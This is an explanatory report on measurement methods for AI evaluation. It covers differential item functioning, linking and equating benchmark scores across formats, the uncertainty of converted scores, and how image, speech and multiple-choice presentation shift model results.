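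The cause of differential item functioning (DIF) is often hard to find. Ercikan and Por describe a study in which bilingual experts reviewed English and French TIMSS questions. In some test booklets, translation problems explained as few as 36% of the DIF cases. The experts' explanations are only hypotheses, because a visible difference in wording does not always change how students solve a question. People who evaluate AI models can test an explanation directly by changing only the suspected feature and running the same models again.

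Whatever the cause, a question with DIF is a poor anchor for converting scores between formats. *An Illustration of a Mantel-Haenszel Procedure to Flag Misbehaving Common Items* (Michaelides, 2008) uses the Mantel-Haenszel method to find such questions among those shared by two versions of a test. All of these checks require results for each question, which *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) urges evaluators to publish. The checks apply equally to agent tasks, since a new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves.

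### Whether different models can be compared at all

Sühr and colleagues make the more basic objection that we cannot assume measurement invariance between models, even within one format. Their example is MMLU, a benchmark with 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. Training a model on law can raise its average score, but it would be absurd to conclude that its general intelligence had increased. Two models with different training can therefore get the same score for different reasons. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) also requires evidence of invariance before researchers use scores to compare an underlying ability across models.

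It is also unclear which population of models the evidence should come from. A school test has a defined population, such as the fourth-graders in a state. Sühr and colleagues ask what a representative sample of language models would be, given that models change quickly and many are related to one another. A question that shows no DIF in current models may still show it in later ones.

The objection is strong against claims about general intelligence, but many claims about AI models are narrower. "This model solved 70% of these tasks in this format" describes the model's performance on those tasks and doesn't require the questions to behave the same way across models. A claim that a new format left one model's results unchanged requires only that the questions behave the same way for that model in both formats, which an evaluator can check by running the model repeatedly in each. Sühr and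 colleagues themselves accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models.

They cite research in which image-recognition models ranked in the same order on newly built copies of a test, although their accuracy changed. But they add that rankings are stable only when the models have the same training data, which language models from rival developers do not have.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested language model rankings more directly. They looked for questions that favoured one of five model families, such as Llama or Qwen, after allowing for ability. They then scored other developers' models on the half of each benchmark with the least DIF, and compared the results with those from random halves that had a similar mix of topics and difficulty.

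The overall rankings hardly changed, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families swapped places. Close pairs, those originally within one percentage point of each other, were much less stable. On four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of them swapped, compared with 11% to 25% on the random halves. On the fifth, about a third swapped on both the low-DIF half and the random halves. Close pairs from the same family also swapped more often than on the random halves, so differences between families explain only part of the effect. No family gained from the low-DIF half on every benchmark, and Zheng and Yang do not regard that half as a better test.

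An evaluator can be fairly confident in the ranking of two models whose scores are far apart, even if some questions favour one of them. A lead of less than one point may depend on which questions the benchmark includes, and a new format that changes how even a few questions behave could reverse it.

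## Converting scores from one format to another

Linking is any method of expressing scores from one test on the scale of another. An evaluator works out a rule, such as "add 12 points", from anchors, which are models or questions that appear in both formats. The evaluator then applies the rule to models that were tested only in the old format. This is the only way to get a score on the new scale for a model that its developer has withdrawn.

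### Four kinds of linking

Robert Mislevy and Robert Linn, two American specialists in educational measurement, sorted links by strength in the early 1990s, and Paul Holland and Neil Dorans revised the scheme in 2006. Their terms differ, but four kinds cover most cases. Here they are from strictest to loosest:

| Kind of link | What the two tests share | What a converted score means | Example from AI |
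|---|---|---|---|
| Equating | The construct, the difficulty (nearly) and the reliability | The score the model would have earned on the other test | Two sets of tasks drawn at random from one pool |
| Calibration | The construct, but not the reliability or the difficulty | An estimate of the same ability, with more noise on one test | A 500-task benchmark and a 50-task version of it |
| Concordance | Similar constructs | The score with the same rank in one particular group of models | SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro |
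| Prediction | Only a correlation | A best guess at the other score | Estimating success at office work from a coding benchmark |

Bennett puts equating, concordance and prediction in the same order, and advises anyone interpreting a comparison to check whether the method used supports it. The same formula will convert between any two columns of numbers, so the calculation can't show whether the comparison is supported. Whether the result is an equating or only a concordance depends on the tests.

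American researchers have compared schools across states by using NAEP to convert each state's test scores to a common scale. Bennett would accept a finding from such a study that a school's fourth-graders scored below the national average. To conclude that they had learned less, the researchers would also need evidence that the states teach similar content, test similar shares of their students and have similar policies on test accommodations.

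Predictions can be badly wrong when they are based on scores from a different kind of task. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, and some forecasters use it to estimate a model's METR time horizon. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such estimates with figures OpenAI and Google published about AI work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

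Naam concludes that the forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do. But the comparison goes from the index to METR's tasks and then from those tasks to company work, and the second step may account for most of the gap. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

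### The conditions for equating

Converted scores are interchangeable only if the link meets strict conditions. Holland and Dorans include these four:

- **Same construct.** Both formats must measure the same ability. A modification fails this condition, however closely the scores agree.
- **Equal reliability.** Scores in both formats must be equally precise. Suppose the pass mark is 50% and a model would average 45% over an unlimited number of tasks. On a 500-task test it has about a 1% chance of passing by luck. On a 50-task test the chance is about one in four, and no conversion can remove that difference.
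- **Symmetry.** Converting a score to the new format and back again must return the original score.
- **The same link in every subgroup.** The rule must not depend on which models the evaluator used to work it out.

The last condition is often the hardest for an AI evaluation to meet. Suppose half the anchor models come from developers who trained them on the new scaffold. Both halves average 50% in the old format, but in the new one the trained models average 65% and the others 59%. A link based on all the models converts 50% to 62%, which is 3 points too low for the trained models and 3 points too high for the others. The evaluator can check for this by calculating the link separately for each developer, or for weak and strong models, although each group will usually be small.

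Holland and Dorans also require equity, which means a test taker should have no reason to prefer one form of the test to the other. In practice no two formats meet all these conditions exactly, so evaluators have to judge whether the violations are small enough to ignore for the decision at hand.

### Mean, linear and equipercentile linking

Suppose 12 anchor models take a benchmark in both formats. They average 50 in the old format, with a standard deviation of 10, and 62 in the new one, with a standard deviation of 8. Another model scored 60 in the old format before its developer withdrew it.

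Mean linking adds the difference between the averages:

new score = old score + (new average − old average) = 60 + (62 − 50) = 72

This assumes that changing the format shifts every score by the same amount. That assumption is false in the example, because the anchors' scores are closer together in the new format.

Linear linking also adjusts for the spread. It gives the model a new score that is as many standard deviations from the average as the old one:

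new score = new average + (new SD / old SD) × (old score − old average) = 62 + 0.8 × 10 = 70

The old score of 60 was one standard deviation above average, and so is the new score of 70.

Linear linking is usually better when there are plenty of anchors, but a dozen models give only a rough estimate of the ratio of the standard deviations. If the anchors' scores in the two formats correlate at 0.9, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.8 runs from about 0.6 to 1.0. We therefore can't quite rule out a ratio of 1, which would make 72 the right answer.

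Ordinary regression gives a third result. It multiplies the slope by the correlation, so the converted score is 62 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 69.2. Regressing in the other direction turns 69.2 into 56.4 instead of 60, because each regression pulls the score towards the average. Regression is suitable for predicting a single missing score, but it fails the symmetry condition, and a series of old scores converted this way would be too close together.

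All three methods can fail near the top of the scale. Linear linking converts an old score of 98 to 100.4, and mean linking converts any old score above 88 to more than 100. Linking the log-odds of the scores avoids scores above 100, because converting log-odds back to a percentage always gives a number between 0 and 100.

Equipercentile linking matches ranks and does not assume a straight line:

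new score = *G*⁻¹(*F*(old score))

*F* gives the share of anchor models that scored no higher than the old score, and *G*⁻¹ gives the new score that the same share did not exceed. If 10 of the 12 anchors scored 60 or less in the old format, then 60 converts to the tenth-lowest score in the new one. This method can fit a curved relationship between old and new scores, for example when a format helps middling models most. Testing companies use it with thousands of students and smooth out irregularities in the score distributions. With 12 models, each conversion depends on one or two models' scores, and the method can't convert the score of a model that beats every anchor.

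### The uncertainty of a converted score

A converted score is less certain than the score it came from. The evaluator worked out the link from a limited number of anchors, and different anchors would have given a slightly different link. This is called linking error. For a linear link based on the same models in both formats, with scores that are roughly normally distributed, it is about:

linking error = new SD × √[ (1 − *r*) / *n* × (2 + (1 + *r*) × *z*²) ]

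Here *r* is the correlation between the anchors' scores in the two formats, *n* is the number of anchors, and *z* is how many standard deviations the old score is from the old average. With 12 anchors and a correlation of 0.9, the linking error is 1.0 points for an old score of 50, 1.4 for 60 and 3.2 for 80. The link is least certain for exceptional models, which are often the ones people most want to compare.

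Two other errors add to this. The old score itself contains noise. The model may also respond to the new format differently from the anchors, which is the model-by-format effect. Suppose every score in the example has a standard error of 2 points:

| Source of uncertainty for the converted score of 70 | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Noise in the old score (2 points × the slope of 0.8) | 1.6 |
| Linking error with 12 anchors | 1.4 |
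| Differences in how models respond to the format | 2.5 |
| Total (square root of the sum of the squares) | 3.3 |

The 2.5-point figure comes from how far the anchors are from the line. A correlation of 0.9 implies a scatter of about 3.6 points. Noise in the two scores accounts for about 2.6 points of that, which leaves 2.5 because errors combine as squares (2.6² + 2.5² ≈ 3.6²).

The 95% confidence interval for the converted score runs from about 63.5 to 76.5, so the 2-point disagreement between mean and linear linking looks minor. Using 48 anchors would halve the linking error but reduce the total error only to about 3.1, because more anchors don't reduce the uncertainty about how a model that never took the new format would have responded to it.

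Linking error also affects all the converted scores at once. If the link is 2 points too high for typical models, every typical model from before the change will look about 2 points too good. This barely affects comparisons between two converted scores that are close together, because the error nearly cancels out. But it can create or hide a jump in a trend at the point where the format changed.

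### How many anchors a link needs

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined how well the public record supports forecasts of AI progress. Part of this audit, which covers evidence up to 12 August 2026, tested two links between old and new versions of a test by fitting this line:

*g*(new score) = *α* + *β* × *g*(old score) + error

The function *g* converts scores to the scale on which the analyst compares them, such as percentage points or log-odds. If the slope *β* is 1, the new version shifts every score by the same amount on that scale, and mean linking is enough. With any other slope, the new version stretches or compresses the differences between models.

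Costa compared METR's time horizons for seven models that had horizons on both Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1. On a logarithmic scale, the line relating new horizons to old ones had a slope of 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). If one model's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it would therefore be about 2.3 times the other's on the new one, and a tenfold difference would become sixteenfold. Raising every old horizon by the same percentage would understate how fast models had improved.

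The slope remained between 1.126 and 1.275 when Costa left out one model at a time. But this check is weak when two models at the same end of the scale change the slope in the same direction. METR's January 2026 table also gives both horizons for seven models, and a line fitted to them has a slope of about 1.26. Without the two early versions of GPT-4, the slope falls to about 1.03. For the other five models, the change looks almost like a constant shift, with horizons averaging 23% longer on the new version.

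Nearly all of the stretch in METR's January figures therefore comes from two models with horizons under 10 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that in this range, longer tasks are barely harder for AI, so a single straight line may be the wrong shape for this link.

**MMLU and MMLU-Pro.** MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge with four options per question. MMLU-Pro, its harder successor, has up to ten options, different questions and more that require reasoning. Costa compared six models that had taken both, and got a different slope on each scale:

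| Scale | Slope from MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Log-odds (logit) | 0.976 |
| Probit (a similar scale based on the normal curve) | 1.043 |
| Percentage points | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.984 |

Suppose, for example, that the new test lowers every model's log-odds by exactly 1. A model that scored 80% on the old test then scores 59.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 90% scores 76.8%. The slope is 1 in log-odds but about 1.7 in percentage points, because the gap between the models has grown from 10 points to 17.3. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim that a new version "just shifted the scores" is ambiguous unless the evaluator names the scale.

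Log-odds suit percentages, but Costa notes that they aren't necessarily the only correct choice. A slope near 1 also doesn't show that MMLU and MMLU-Pro measure the same thing. Costa treats the comparison as a stress test of linking methods rather than an equating because the test's content changed.

Both links also rest on very few models. Costa calculates that with six or seven anchors, an analyst has an 80% chance of detecting that a slope differs from 1 only if the difference is about 25%. The confidence interval for the MMLU slope in log-odds runs from 0.793 to 1.159, so the new test could be compressing the differences between models by a fifth or stretching them by a sixth. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 23 common models for MMLU and 31 for METR's horizons, but METR re-estimated only 14 models for version 1.1.

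These numbers apply if new anchors are as noisy and as widely spread as the existing ones. If the anchors' old scores have twice the standard deviation, an evaluator needs only about a quarter as many anchors for the same precision. The evaluator still needs some anchors in the middle, because with only very weak and very strong models, they can't tell whether the true relationship is curved.

Costa also points out that the fitted lines treat the old scores as exact. Noise in the old scores makes the fitted slope flatter than the true one. Methods that allow for errors in both scores, such as Deming regression, would be better when the evaluator knows how large those errors are.

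### Linking with item response theory

The scale for ability and difficulty in item response theory (IRT) has no natural zero or unit. If an evaluator fits IRT separately to the old and new formats, a model might have an ability of 1.0 on one scale and 0.3 on the other without having changed at all. Two numbers, *A* and *B*, line up the scales:

*θ*(new) = *A* × *θ*(old) + *B*

The evaluator can find them from questions that are identical in both formats, such as those that never had a picture. The mean-sigma method compares the difficulties, *b*, of these common questions:

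*A* = SD of *b*(new) / SD of *b*(old)

*B* = average of *b*(new) − *A* × average of *b*(old)

Suppose the common questions have an average difficulty of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the old scale, and an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8 on the new one. Then *A* is 0.8 and *B* is −0.5, so an ability of 1.0 on the old scale becomes 0.3 on the new one. Common questions that show differential item functioning (DIF) would distort *A* and *B*, so the evaluator should remove them first.

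If the new format changed every question, the evaluator can use models tested in both formats and put their abilities into the same formulas in place of the difficulties. This treats each model as equally able in both formats and attributes any overall shift to the questions.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used common models on a large scale in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*. They built an adaptive test, which chooses each question according to how the model has done so far. Two models may see quite different questions, so researchers have to compare the models' estimated abilities rather than their percentages of correct answers. The accuracy of those estimates depends on how accurately the question difficulties were measured.

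Li and colleagues estimated the difficulties from the results of more than 3,000 models on five benchmarks. Fitting all the questions at once would have taken too much computing, so they divided the questions into groups of at least 100, fitted IRT to each group and put the estimates on a common scale with the mean-sigma method. Every model had answered every question, so all the models could serve as anchors. On HellaSwag, the adaptive test needed 41 questions to come close to the abilities estimated from the full set of 5,600. The average error was 0.157, on a scale where models range from about −3 to 3.

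Schools can rarely link tests this way because no student could answer thousands of questions. But Li and colleagues were linking parts of the same benchmarks in the same format, with far more models than a bridge study is likely to have. If an evaluator gave the adaptive test in a harder format and kept the old difficulty estimates, every model would look less able. The evaluator would have to re-estimate the difficulties in the new format and then link the two scales.

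Another method keeps the anchors' values fixed and fits everything else around them. Zhu (2026) used it in *The Price of Intelligence* to put 782 models on one scale from their scores on 64 benchmarks. Ten of the benchmarks served as anchors between older and newer models. Each anchor needed at least ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024 and still had to separate the later models from one another.

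Zhu could test nine of the ten anchors for differential item functioning (DIF) between older and newer models, and found it in six. The pattern was consistent with newer models having seen the questions in training. Removing those six anchors hardly changed the ranking of the models (the rank correlation between the two versions of the scale was 0.998), but it did change the distances between the models' scores.

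Those distances mattered because Zhu used the scale to estimate how fast the price of AI of a given quality was falling. The estimates ranged from about 29% to 59% a year, depending on the anchors and on how the analysis handled measurement error. With two of the three ways of handling error, removing the suspect anchors roughly halved the estimated share of the price drop that came from better models. With the third, the effect of removing them was smaller and could have been zero. A link can therefore keep models in the right order and still be a poor basis for claims about how much they improved.

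The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also used IRT in its May 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to Costa, CAISI combined it with a fixed scaffold and a budget in weighted tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Fixing both matters because standard IRT has terms for the model's ability and the question's difficulty, but none for the scaffold. If one model had better tools or more time, any resulting gain would appear as higher ability. The resulting scale describes models under that scaffold and budget, so changing either would require a new link.

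### Joining METR's longer tasks to its older ones

The best models could do nearly all the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, so METR needed harder ones. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America. A trend that spans both sets of tasks therefore depends on how comparable the two sets are.

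Time horizons have an advantage here over most scores because METR measures difficulty in human working time, which can connect two sets of tasks even if they have no task in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no such outside scale. Nguyen and Fithian explain that the lack of one lets the index combine many different benchmarks but makes its numbers harder to interpret.

The connection works only if tasks that take people the same amount of time are about equally hard for AI in both sets. It also needs accurate human times, which are hardest to get for long tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR had overestimated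 the times for the long tasks but not the short ones, horizons would jump where the new tasks take over, which would look like progress.

To check whether human time puts the old and new tasks on the same scale, an evaluator can take several models that solve some but not all of the tasks in each set and estimate their time horizons from each set separately. If the new tasks give every model a horizon about 30% longer, the evaluator can correct for that. If the difference varies widely between models, human time has not put the two sets on the same scale. The very best models work poorly for this check because they solve nearly all the old tasks, and early models work poorly because they fail nearly all the new ones.

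METR also added open-ended tasks, including one in which a model designs a new AI evaluation and METR's researchers judge whether it is useful. According to Newsroom America, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These quality ratings belong on a separate scale because there is no obvious way to convert them into hours, and the tasks may depend on a different ability.

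### When to refuse a conversion

An evaluator should not convert scores between formats if the new format changed what the test measures. In that case, a link between the formats can at most predict a score on one from a score on the other, and the evaluator should label the result as a prediction.

For other changes, the best test is to leave out one anchor at a time, work out the link from the rest, and compare the omitted model's converted score with its real score in the new format. The error can be large. In METR's January figures, a line fitted to the other six models converts Opus 4.5's old horizon of 289 minutes to about 530 minutes, but METR measured 320. The estimate is too high because the line extends the steep slope set by the early GPT-4 models to a model beyond all the other anchors.

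If the conversion's typical error is larger than the difference that matters for the decision, the evaluator should not use the conversion. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 65 in the new format. The converted score of 70 in the earlier example has an interval that starts at 63.5, so the evaluator can't tell whether the withdrawn model would have reached the threshold.

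Converting scores close to a ceiling is also risky. Five models that score between 96% and 97% in the old format could be separated by a single question, but their scores on a harder version might be 20 points apart, and no formula can recover that spread from the old scores. The same caution applies to scores outside the range of the anchors. For example, METR's long-run trend uses unconverted old horizons for models from before 2023. Converting them would have been guesswork, because they were all weaker than every one of the seven models with both old and new horizons.

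When a conversion fails these tests, the evaluator can end the old series and start a new scale. Publishing the anchor models' scores on both scales lets readers see the size of the break, but the change of scale still limits what anyone can claim across it. Bennett describes a state that replaces its achievement test and finds that fewer students reach the proficient level. The state can report the drop but should not conclude that its students are becoming less able, because the drop may come mostly from the change of test.

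An evaluator who starts a new scale may still be able to link it to the old one later. If they keep the old tasks, the old scaffold and the answers to every question, they can add anchors by running new models in both formats as they appear. Ten more models over the next year may make possible a conversion that today's seven can't support.

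## Changing how questions are presented and answered

Evaluators can present the same question as text, an image or speech, and can have the model choose an option or write its own answer. Changing either the presentation or the answer format can move scores by tens of points, whereas school test scores typically fell by about two to six points when tests moved from paper to screen. The effect also varies a great deal between models.

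### Questions as images

An evaluator can present a written question visually by rendering its text as an image or by replacing some of its words with pictures of the things they name. The model has to read the words in a rendered question, but it has to recognise an object when a picture of a playing card replaces the word "card".

In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced words with pictures in MMLU questions. They kept a question only if Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the written version correctly, failed when the words were removed, and succeeded when captions of the pictures replaced the missing words. This left 1,516 questions with an average of 4.6 pictures each. All 42 models scored lower with pictures, losing between 4.2 and 47.4 percentage points, with an average loss of 19.6. The average loss was 13.5 points with one picture and about 20 with more than one.

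Pictures also make the input longer, which could lower scores on its own. To test this, Hua and colleagues put the words back and added blank white images of the same size. Accuracy stayed within one point of the text-only score, so length was not the cause. When they instead replaced each word with an image of the printed word, accuracy fell much less than with pictures of objects. Most of the loss on this test therefore comes from failures to recognise what the pictures show.

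Some of the pictures may have been unclear. Two people tried to identify 213 of them and were right 92% and 89% of the time, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. At that rate, if their errors were independent, a person would misread at least one picture in more than a third of the questions. Not every misreading would change the answer, but part of the 19.6 points may be due to unclear pictures rather than the models.

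*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models on 1,500 questions, each presented both as ordinary text and as a picture of that text. When the questions were pictures, the score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell 1.6 points, from 81.9% to 80.3%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell 11.7 points, from 69.5% to 57.8%. One smaller model lost 31 points and another only 0.3.

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, also rendered questions as images, testing seven models on seven benchmarks. Both studies used questions from MMLU, so we can compare their results for two of the models:

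| Model | Study | Text | Image | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Liu and colleagues | 76.0% | 68.5% | 7.5 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Sun and colleagues | 78.4% | 71.0% | 7.4 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Liu and colleagues | 83.2% | 70.2% | 13.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Sun and colleagues | 92.3% | 90.9% | 1.4 points |

The studies agree closely on Qwen3-VL-8B but not at all on GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's text scores also differ by nine points, so the studies probably used different questions or model settings. Whatever the cause, an evaluator can't assume that GPT-5.2 would lose the same 12 points on images in another test. Hua and colleagues found the same problem when they compared their results with those from SEAM, another benchmark of this kind. Among the eight models tested on both, accuracy correlated strongly between the benchmarks, but the size of the loss on images did not (−0.03).

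The appearance of the text also affects scores. In tests by Sun and colleagues, changing the font moved accuracy by up to 38 percentage points, and a handwriting font lowered it the most. Liu and colleagues found that very small print lowered scores and that a font size of 32 to 48 points usually worked best.

Presenting text as images can raise scores. Sun and colleagues tested five models on QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers, giving them either the text of a paper or pictures of its pages. All five scored higher with the pictures, and GPT-5.2 rose from 51.9% to 77.3%. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because models have seen many such pages in training. The plain text may also have lost layout that helps a reader find information. Evaluators therefore can't assume that text is the neutral format and that images only add difficulty.

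### Questions as speech

Speech models show much larger losses on questions that need reasoning. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, compared speech models answering spoken questions with the text models they were built on, or close relatives, answering written ones. These are the losses in percentage points for two of the speech models:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Kimi-Audio-7B |
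|---|---|---|
| Six simpler tests (average) | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Elementary mathematics | 7.9 | 16.1 |
| High school mathematics | 18.7 | 21.6 |
| College mathematics | 32.6 | 50.0 |

The text and speech scores come from different versions of a model, so the drops in score also reflect any ability the models lost when they were trained to handle speech. Giving the speech model the same questions in writing would separate that loss from the effect of the spoken format. Cui and colleagues also capped mathematics answers at 512 tokens, which may have cut off some long solutions.

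A token limit is especially unfair to a model that reasons in speech. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) compared a model that reasoned in text with one that reasoned in speech on school math problems. Their accuracy was similar, but the written reasoning took an average of 119 tokens and the spoken reasoning 369. A 250-token limit would cut off many of the spoken solutions while leaving most of the written ones intact.

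The largest reported gap comes from *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which adapted 2,931 questions for speech and tested 12 voice systems. On competition mathematics, GPT-5 scored 74.8% in text and OpenAI's voice model, GPT-realtime, scored 6.1%. On factual recall, the scores were 48.3% and 27.4%. But GPT-realtime is a different model, built to reply almost at once, while GPT-5 can work on a problem before it answers. Lin and colleagues say their study can't isolate the effect of speech. The 68.7-point gap is therefore poor evidence of how speech affects a given model, though it is good evidence about which product to use for help with mathematics.

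Average gaps can also depend on a few unusual tasks. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) traced most of one model's drop in score on a set of reasoning tasks to a single puzzle about who is lying. On another set of 2,420 reasoning questions, the same model scored 34.3 points higher with speech than with text. Part of that difference came from clues in the sound that the text left out, so the written version was not the same test. Another part came from how the model formatted its answers.

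### Why models do worse on images

A model might fail a question shown as an image because it can't read the question, or because it reads the question but answers it differently. Sun and colleagues found an example of the second. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.6% with text and 30.7% with images. Its answers averaged 617 characters with text and 32 with images, because it skipped the working and stated a result.

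They then added "Please think step-by-step" to the picture, and the score rose to 87.0%. Fine-tuning worked even better, raising the image score to 92.7%, against 94.1% for text. It took about two hours on one graphics processor and used about 7,000 GSM8K problems, pairing each image with a correct solution that the model had written for the text version. A developer's next release can therefore close a gap of more than 60 points, which would make any conversion between scores in the two formats invalid.

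The gap between text and image scores can also shrink because the text score falls, which an evaluator who sees only the gap would miss. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on MMLU instead, its gap on MMLU fell from 7.4 points to 0.5, but the image score rose by only 0.7 points while the text score fell by 6.2.

Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, tested whether misreading was to blame. They rendered 500 mathematics problems as images and asked Qwen3-VL-8B both to copy out each problem and, separately, to solve it:

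| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the text correctly | 351 | 133 |
| Copied the text incorrectly | 5 | 11 |

Of the 144 wrong answers, 133 (92%) came on problems that the model had copied correctly. A high percentage was almost inevitable, because the model copied 97% of all the problems correctly. The model also gets about 122 of the 500 problems wrong when they are given as text, so most of the 133 errors may have nothing to do with the image.

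A third condition gives stronger evidence. Lau and colleagues had each model copy out the problem and then solve it from its own copy:

| Model | Original text | Model's own copy | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1% | 44.7% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9% | 52.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5% | 76.4% | 70.9% |

All four models did about as well from their own copies as from the original text, but worse from the image. This suggests that misreading was not the main problem, because the copies would have contained the same mistakes and the scores would have stayed low. More recent models also score lower when questions are shown as images. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3.6 Flash fell from 82.0% to 77.8% and the open model Gemma 4 31B from 76.1% to 66.0%.

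Lau and colleagues' findings on the length of reasoning differ from those of Sun and colleagues. In Lau and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote slightly more for images (985 tokens on average) than for text (949). The instructions probably explain the difference, because Lau and colleagues told the models to reason step by step in both formats. They found a 4.7-point loss, which is close to the 6.6-point gap from the text score that remained in Sun and colleagues' study after a similar instruction. Skipped reasoning would then account for the very large losses, and something else for the remaining loss of about five points. Sun and colleagues caution that their evidence does not establish the cause.

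Liu and colleagues blame perception instead. They note that small print and handwriting hurt performance, and that Qwen3-VL-8B reads text better than InternVL3.5-8B and lost less accuracy. But two models are weak evidence for that link, and Sun and colleagues found the reverse on MMLU, where InternVL3.5-8B lost 2.2 points and Qwen3-VL-8B lost 7.4. The handwriting result is also inconclusive. When Sun and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B and an older InternVL model transcribe handwritten questions, the models got only 1% to 6% of the words wrong, and those errors did not predict which questions they failed.

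Passing a transcription check therefore does not show that a format is harmless. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reached the same conclusion with passages of evidence, which models could copy almost perfectly from an image but still used differently than when they received the same passages as text. A failed check can reveal that a format is harmful, but to show that an image is harmless, the evaluator has to compare answers from the image with answers from the text.

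### Whether lost reasoning belongs to the construct

If a benchmark is meant to measure mathematical ability and a model stops showing its working when the problems arrive as images, one view is that the image version has an access problem, meaning that the format keeps the model from using an ability it has. Qwen3-VL-8B could read the GSM8K problems and knew how to solve them, and one extra sentence restored most of its lost accuracy. On this view, the 30.7% it scored on the image version understates its mathematical ability.

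The opposing view is that judging how much work a problem needs is part of solving it. People who photograph their homework don't usually add an instruction to think step by step, so they will get the careless answers. Models also differ in this respect, seemingly because they differ in ability. In the tests by Hua and colleagues, models trained to reason lost an average of 10.1 points, while the others lost 25.5. Asking three of the others to reason step by step did not reliably reduce their losses.

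In most cases, the claim the evaluation is meant to support determines how to treat the lost reasoning. If the claim is about what a model can do, including what a malicious user could get from it, the lost reasoning is construct-irrelevant and the evaluator should ask for reasoning in both formats. If the claim is about how a product behaves when users send it photographs, the lost reasoning counts, and asking for reasoning would be a modification.

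Either way, the evaluator should also try the instruction on the text version, which completes the two-by-two design. Sun and colleagues did not test this combination. Another model they tested, Pixtral-12B, scored 3.8% on GSM8K with text, 8.1% with images, and 73.2% with images and the instruction. It was barely reasoning in either format without the instruction, so the instruction would probably have raised the text score as well. If so, the instruction made the test easier for Pixtral rather than removing an obstacle specific to images.

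### Multiple choice and free response

A multiple-choice question asks the model to recognise the right answer, and a free-response question asks it to produce one. Multiple choice also lets the model guess. If a model knows some of the answers and picks at random among *m* options for the rest, the share it knows is:

share known = (score − 1/*m*) / (1 − 1/*m*)

With four options, the formula corrects a score of 70% to (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 60%. But models rarely guess at random. A model that knows 40% of the answers and can rule out two of the four options on the remaining questions will also score 70% on average. The formula would then overstate its knowledge by 20 percentage points.

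Multiple-choice options can give away the answer by themselves. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to choose among the options without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%, the model scored 23% from the options alone before this training and 41% after it. On MMMU-Pro, which asks about images, the trained model scored 51% without seeing the question or the image. This shows that the options contain clues, though not every model necessarily uses them.

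Chandak and colleagues also compared ways of grading one model on difficult mathematics problems. Their standard was a program that checks whether a freely written answer is correct. Multiple-choice grading agreed with the program at 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In 85% of the disagreements, the model got credit on multiple choice for a problem it could not solve without the options.

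*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compared how models did on the same calculation problems when they chose from options and when they wrote code to compute the result. Some models calculated a badly wrong value, noted that it was not among the options and picked the nearest one, which was correct. The options also hid mistakes in the test itself. Removing 19 of the 67 problem templates because their answer keys were suspect raised scores by 6 to 18 points with code but by only 2 to 6 points with options.

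The number of answer options can also affect accuracy. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted* (2025), GPT-3.5's accuracy in choosing the final answer differed by 12 points between 5 and 11 options on one version of a mathematics test, while the accuracy of its reasoning differed by less than 2 points. For GPT-4o, the number of options made no significant difference on that test.

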